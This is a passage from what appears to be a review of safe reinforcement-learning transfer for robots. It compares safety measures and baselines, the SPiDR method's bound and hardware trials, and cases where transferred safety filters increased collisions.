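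$F$ also has to come from the right baseline. Srinivasan and colleagues' plain SAC agent had also been pre-trained, so comparing falls against it shows what the safety critic added, but not whether pre-training was worthwhile. Luo and colleagues' pooled critic likewise used the same source logs as MESA. It's a good baseline for deciding how to use existing logs, because the source accidents have already happened and $w$ can be zero. An agent that learns from scratch, such as the one Grbic and Risi included, is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to cause new source accidents.

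### Different measures can favour different methods

The papers measure safety in different ways, and these measures can rank the same two robots in opposite orders. Srinivasan and colleagues report how often a robot falls, Luo and colleagues add up violations during learning, and Cho and Sun plot average cost. Li and colleagues count unsafe steps, while Tabbara and colleagues count episodes with at least one collision.

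Suppose one robot touches a wall for one step in 10 of its 100 episodes. Another enters a hazard in 2 of its 100 episodes but stays there for 50 steps each time. The first robot has five times as many unsafe episodes, but the second has ten times as many unsafe steps. Which is safer depends on whether the harm comes from the contact itself or from how long it lasts.

A low accident rate can also add up to many accidents over a long training run. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their simulated four-legged robot 500,000 steps to learn its new task, in episodes of at most 500 steps. That makes at least 1,000 episodes, so a 5 percent fall rate means roughly 50 falls or more, which might destroy a real robot.

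Results on the same robot are not necessarily comparable either. Several of these studies use HalfCheetah, but Luo and colleagues define failure as the robot hitting its head on the floor, while Li and colleagues define it as running too fast. Grbic and Risi, Yang and colleagues, and As and colleagues all used Safety Gym tasks, but each group chose its own changes between training and testing. CRAX, a 2026 benchmark, includes transfer from easier to harder levels, which offers a more direct way to compare methods on the same change. A benchmark for safe transfer would also need to give every method the same source data and count every incident on the target task from the first step, including those in any log the agent receives.

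### Three tests of one method by other groups

Researchers often run someone else's method as a baseline. This is weaker evidence than a replication, because they usually change the tasks and have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. But it shows whether the method works outside its designers' experiments.

Three groups tried Xu and Zhu's method and got different results. It stayed safe in Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld but didn't reduce violations in Moeini and colleagues' speed-limit tasks. Li and colleagues couldn't get it to work well enough to include in their comparison.

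These results don't contradict the proof. Ni and Kamgarpour gave every method a starting policy that was already safe on all the tasks, as the guarantee requires. But the results suggest that the method is hard to use without such a policy or accurate cost estimates.

Li and colleagues also left out the methods of Cho and Sun and of Khattar and colleagues, so their experiments don't show whether an agent that infers its task is safer than one that updates its policy when both have enough data to work well. They used the same hyperparameters for their own method and the two PEARL baselines. This makes the comparison simple, but those hyperparameters may not suit all three methods equally.

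### What happens outside simulation

Most of the evidence for transferring a safety critic or a safe meta-policy comes from simulation. Some researchers test robustness by changing the simulator between training and testing. Ju and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 on flat ground, then tested it on uneven ground and with noisy sensors, noisy actions and external pushes. They chose these changes to imitate the usual ways walking robots fail. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can include only differences the researchers think of and the simulator can represent.

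The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* explains why a successful move to hardware can still be unsafe. It gives examples that success rates alone would miss. A robot may place objects as accurately as before but press too hard, or it may still avoid collisions but have less room to recover from a mistake. A safety system may also intervene too late on real hardware even though the robot usually completes its task.

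The existing hardware results are encouraging, but most involve the same task in simulation and reality. Chuang and colleagues' filter made a real robot hand drop objects less often, and Xiao and colleagues adapted a model of a radio-controlled car to new disturbances. Recovery RL's trials on a surgical robot did not involve a new task.

*SafeLoop* (2026) describes another hardware test, in which two robot arms fold cloth, stack cups and put a toy in a drawer. A vision-language-action model controls the arms by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. A network predicts four kinds of risk from the images, and a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning determines when to move the arms back to an earlier safe position. The model then generates a new movement, which may be safer.

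The researchers moved the decision policy from simulation to the real arms without changing it, but they first had to train the risk predictor further on labelled real-world images. Over 25 runs of each task, the system reduced hazards by about 78 percent on average, while the arms succeeded about as often as before. The decision policy could transfer unchanged because it received only the four risk estimates, which mean the same thing in both settings. This is good evidence for separating perception from decisions.

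Hardware results are also difficult to reproduce. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) points out that many studies of reinforcement learning on real robots rely on customised hardware or proprietary software, so another group that gets a different result may be unable to tell whether the method or the setup caused it.

### One cautious policy that never adapts

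Engineers usually prepare a policy for an unfamiliar robot with domain randomisation. They train the policy in many simulators with different friction, masses or motor strengths, so that it learns behaviour that works in all of them. They can include safety by requiring the average cost over these simulators to stay below the limit.

As and colleagues show why this may fail. The average can hide a few simulators in which the policy is dangerous, and the real robot may behave differently from all of them. They prove that a policy's real cost satisfies

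$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the settings of a random simulator, and $C_\xi$ is the expected cost in it. $D_\xi$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. The inner average is over the states and actions that occur in simulation. $L_C$ limits how quickly the real expected cost can change between nearby states.

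In the corridor, suppose the simulator's brakes slow the robot by 5 metres per second every second, and the real brakes by only 2.5. At fifty decisions a second, one step of full braking leaves the two speeds 0.05 metres per second apart, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.05. The total variation used in other bounds would be 1, its maximum. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_C = 1$, a gap of 0.05 at every step still adds about 5 units to the bound on cost.

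Nobody can calculate this gap without data from the real robot. SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At each step of training, $n$ simulators with different settings start from the same state and action, and each predicts the next state. The algorithm adds their disagreement to the safety cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

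where $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of simulator $i$'s prediction and $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. The rest of training stays the same, so engineers can use SPiDR with existing algorithms for CMDPs.

This penalty favours gentle behaviour. Suppose the robot chooses what fraction of its braking power to use, and the simulators differ only in how strong the brakes are. At half power, the predicted speeds differ by half as much, so their variance falls to a quarter. Stopping takes twice as many steps, so the total penalty halves. The robot therefore has a reason to start braking early.

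The safety proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the real gap. The penalty can be too small if every simulator makes the same mistake. For example, if none of them includes a loose wheel, their predictions will agree on its effect, and the penalty won't reflect the danger. SPiDR was still the only method that met the safety limit in one such test, where the simulated race car used for training lacked some effects present in the test simulator.

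### Trials on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They ran each trained policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots, whereas SPiDR met the limit on both. This is a strong reason not to rely on simulated safety results, which include most of those in the table.

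Caution did not reduce reward much in these tests. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomisation, because domain randomisation's less cautious policies often drove past their target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot, and SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, an earlier method designed to cope with uncertain dynamics, followed its commands in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest. However, As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

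The robot did not fall in any of the fifty trials, ten for each of five trained policies. This is a good result for a walking robot, but it is consistent with a true fall rate of up to about 6 percent.

In further simulations, SPiDR stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while domain randomisation exceeded it on all six. On the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators per prediction, eight were enough, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. A version that controlled a simulated cart and pole from camera images also stayed within the limit. However, As and colleagues compared SPiDR only with other methods that do not adapt, so these experiments don't show whether a safe meta-policy would do better.

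### When adapting is worth the risk

Engineers can test a fixed policy before use, and it won't change afterwards. This is a major advantage over a policy that learns on the target task, so adaptation is only worthwhile if its benefits outweigh that advantage.

Learning on the real system may be necessary when no fixed policy is both safe and useful. SPiDR's guarantee assumes that some policy still meets the limit after the penalty is added. If none does, engineers have to improve the simulator or use safe learning on the real system, according to As and colleagues. Even when a safe policy exists, it may avoid actions that are safe on the real robot but uncertain in simulation.

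Otherwise the choice depends on how long the robot will benefit from what it learns. Suppose adapting earns $g$ extra reward per day for $N$ days and causes $A$ extra incidents on average, each as bad as losing $k$ units of reward. Then adapting is worthwhile if $gN > kA$.

For example, a delivery robot might make 5 more deliveries a day after adapting. If adaptation causes half a collision on average, and a collision is as bad as losing 400 deliveries, the robot needs 40 days to make up for the expected loss. Adapting makes sense if the floor stays the same for a year, but not if it changes every month. When an incident could injure someone, this trade-off is hard to defend, and the robot should adapt only if it can stay safe throughout.

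The start of adaptation needs particular care. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* cites a finding by Yin and colleagues that SAC loses performance when training continues on a real robot after simulation. SQRL, MESA and the method of Li and colleagues all build on SAC. A drop in reward is not necessarily a safety problem, but for a walking robot it may well mean a fall.

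The two approaches can also work together. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent starts from a safe policy, and they suggest As and colleagues' algorithm as one way to find it. As and colleagues call for methods that combine policies from simulation with safe exploration. The case for adapting is strongest when a robot can learn about its task without causing harm, because $A$ is then close to zero.

### When transfer makes a robot less safe

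Transferred safety knowledge has made agents less safe in several experiments. Knight and Achiam's wheeled robot, trained among walls, incurred far more safety cost among poles than a robot trained among poles from scratch. On one of Daaboul and colleagues' layouts, a meta-trained policy incurred far more safety cost than a randomly initialized one.

Tabbara and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence. Their filter reduced the collision rate by 35 and 22 percentage points on two unfamiliar robots. On another robot, Piper, the rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the filter helped on only one of five tasks. Each collision rate comes from 250 episodes, so if the episodes are independent, a rise this small could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that the filter failed to help Piper than that it did harm.

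A reduced version of the same filter, which did not use the distance and direction from the arm to nearby objects, caused clearer harm. On Franka-Panda, a robot with seven joints per arm, it raised the collision rate from 66.0 to 79.2 percent. All the robots in training had six joints per arm. The increase is more than three times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these two sets of episodes. The full filter lowered the rate to 60.4 percent, which suggests that the missing information mattered, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind for this test.

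A filter can also reduce the number of collisions while the average collision becomes more forceful, which a collision count alone would not show. Tabbara and colleagues built another version of the filter on a different vision system, and it reduced collisions on unfamiliar robots from 64.1 to 53.8 percent of episodes. But the average contact force rose from 180 to 247 newtons across all episodes, counting those without a collision as zero, and from about 280 to 459 newtons across episodes with a collision. The force varied a lot between the five trained models, so the exact increase is uncertain.

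The full filter intervened on 13.2 percent of steps with familiar robots but only 9.2 percent with unfamiliar ones, although the unfamiliar robots collided more often. This suggests that the filter failed to detect some dangers on the unfamiliar robots. If so, a better recovery policy would not be enough, because the filter would still activate it too rarely.

An engineer can look for such failures by leaving out each source robot or task in turn and checking the worst result as well as the average. Before relying on the critic, the engineer could have it only issue warnings on the real target while a trusted controller runs the robot, then check whether those warnings match the near misses that occur.
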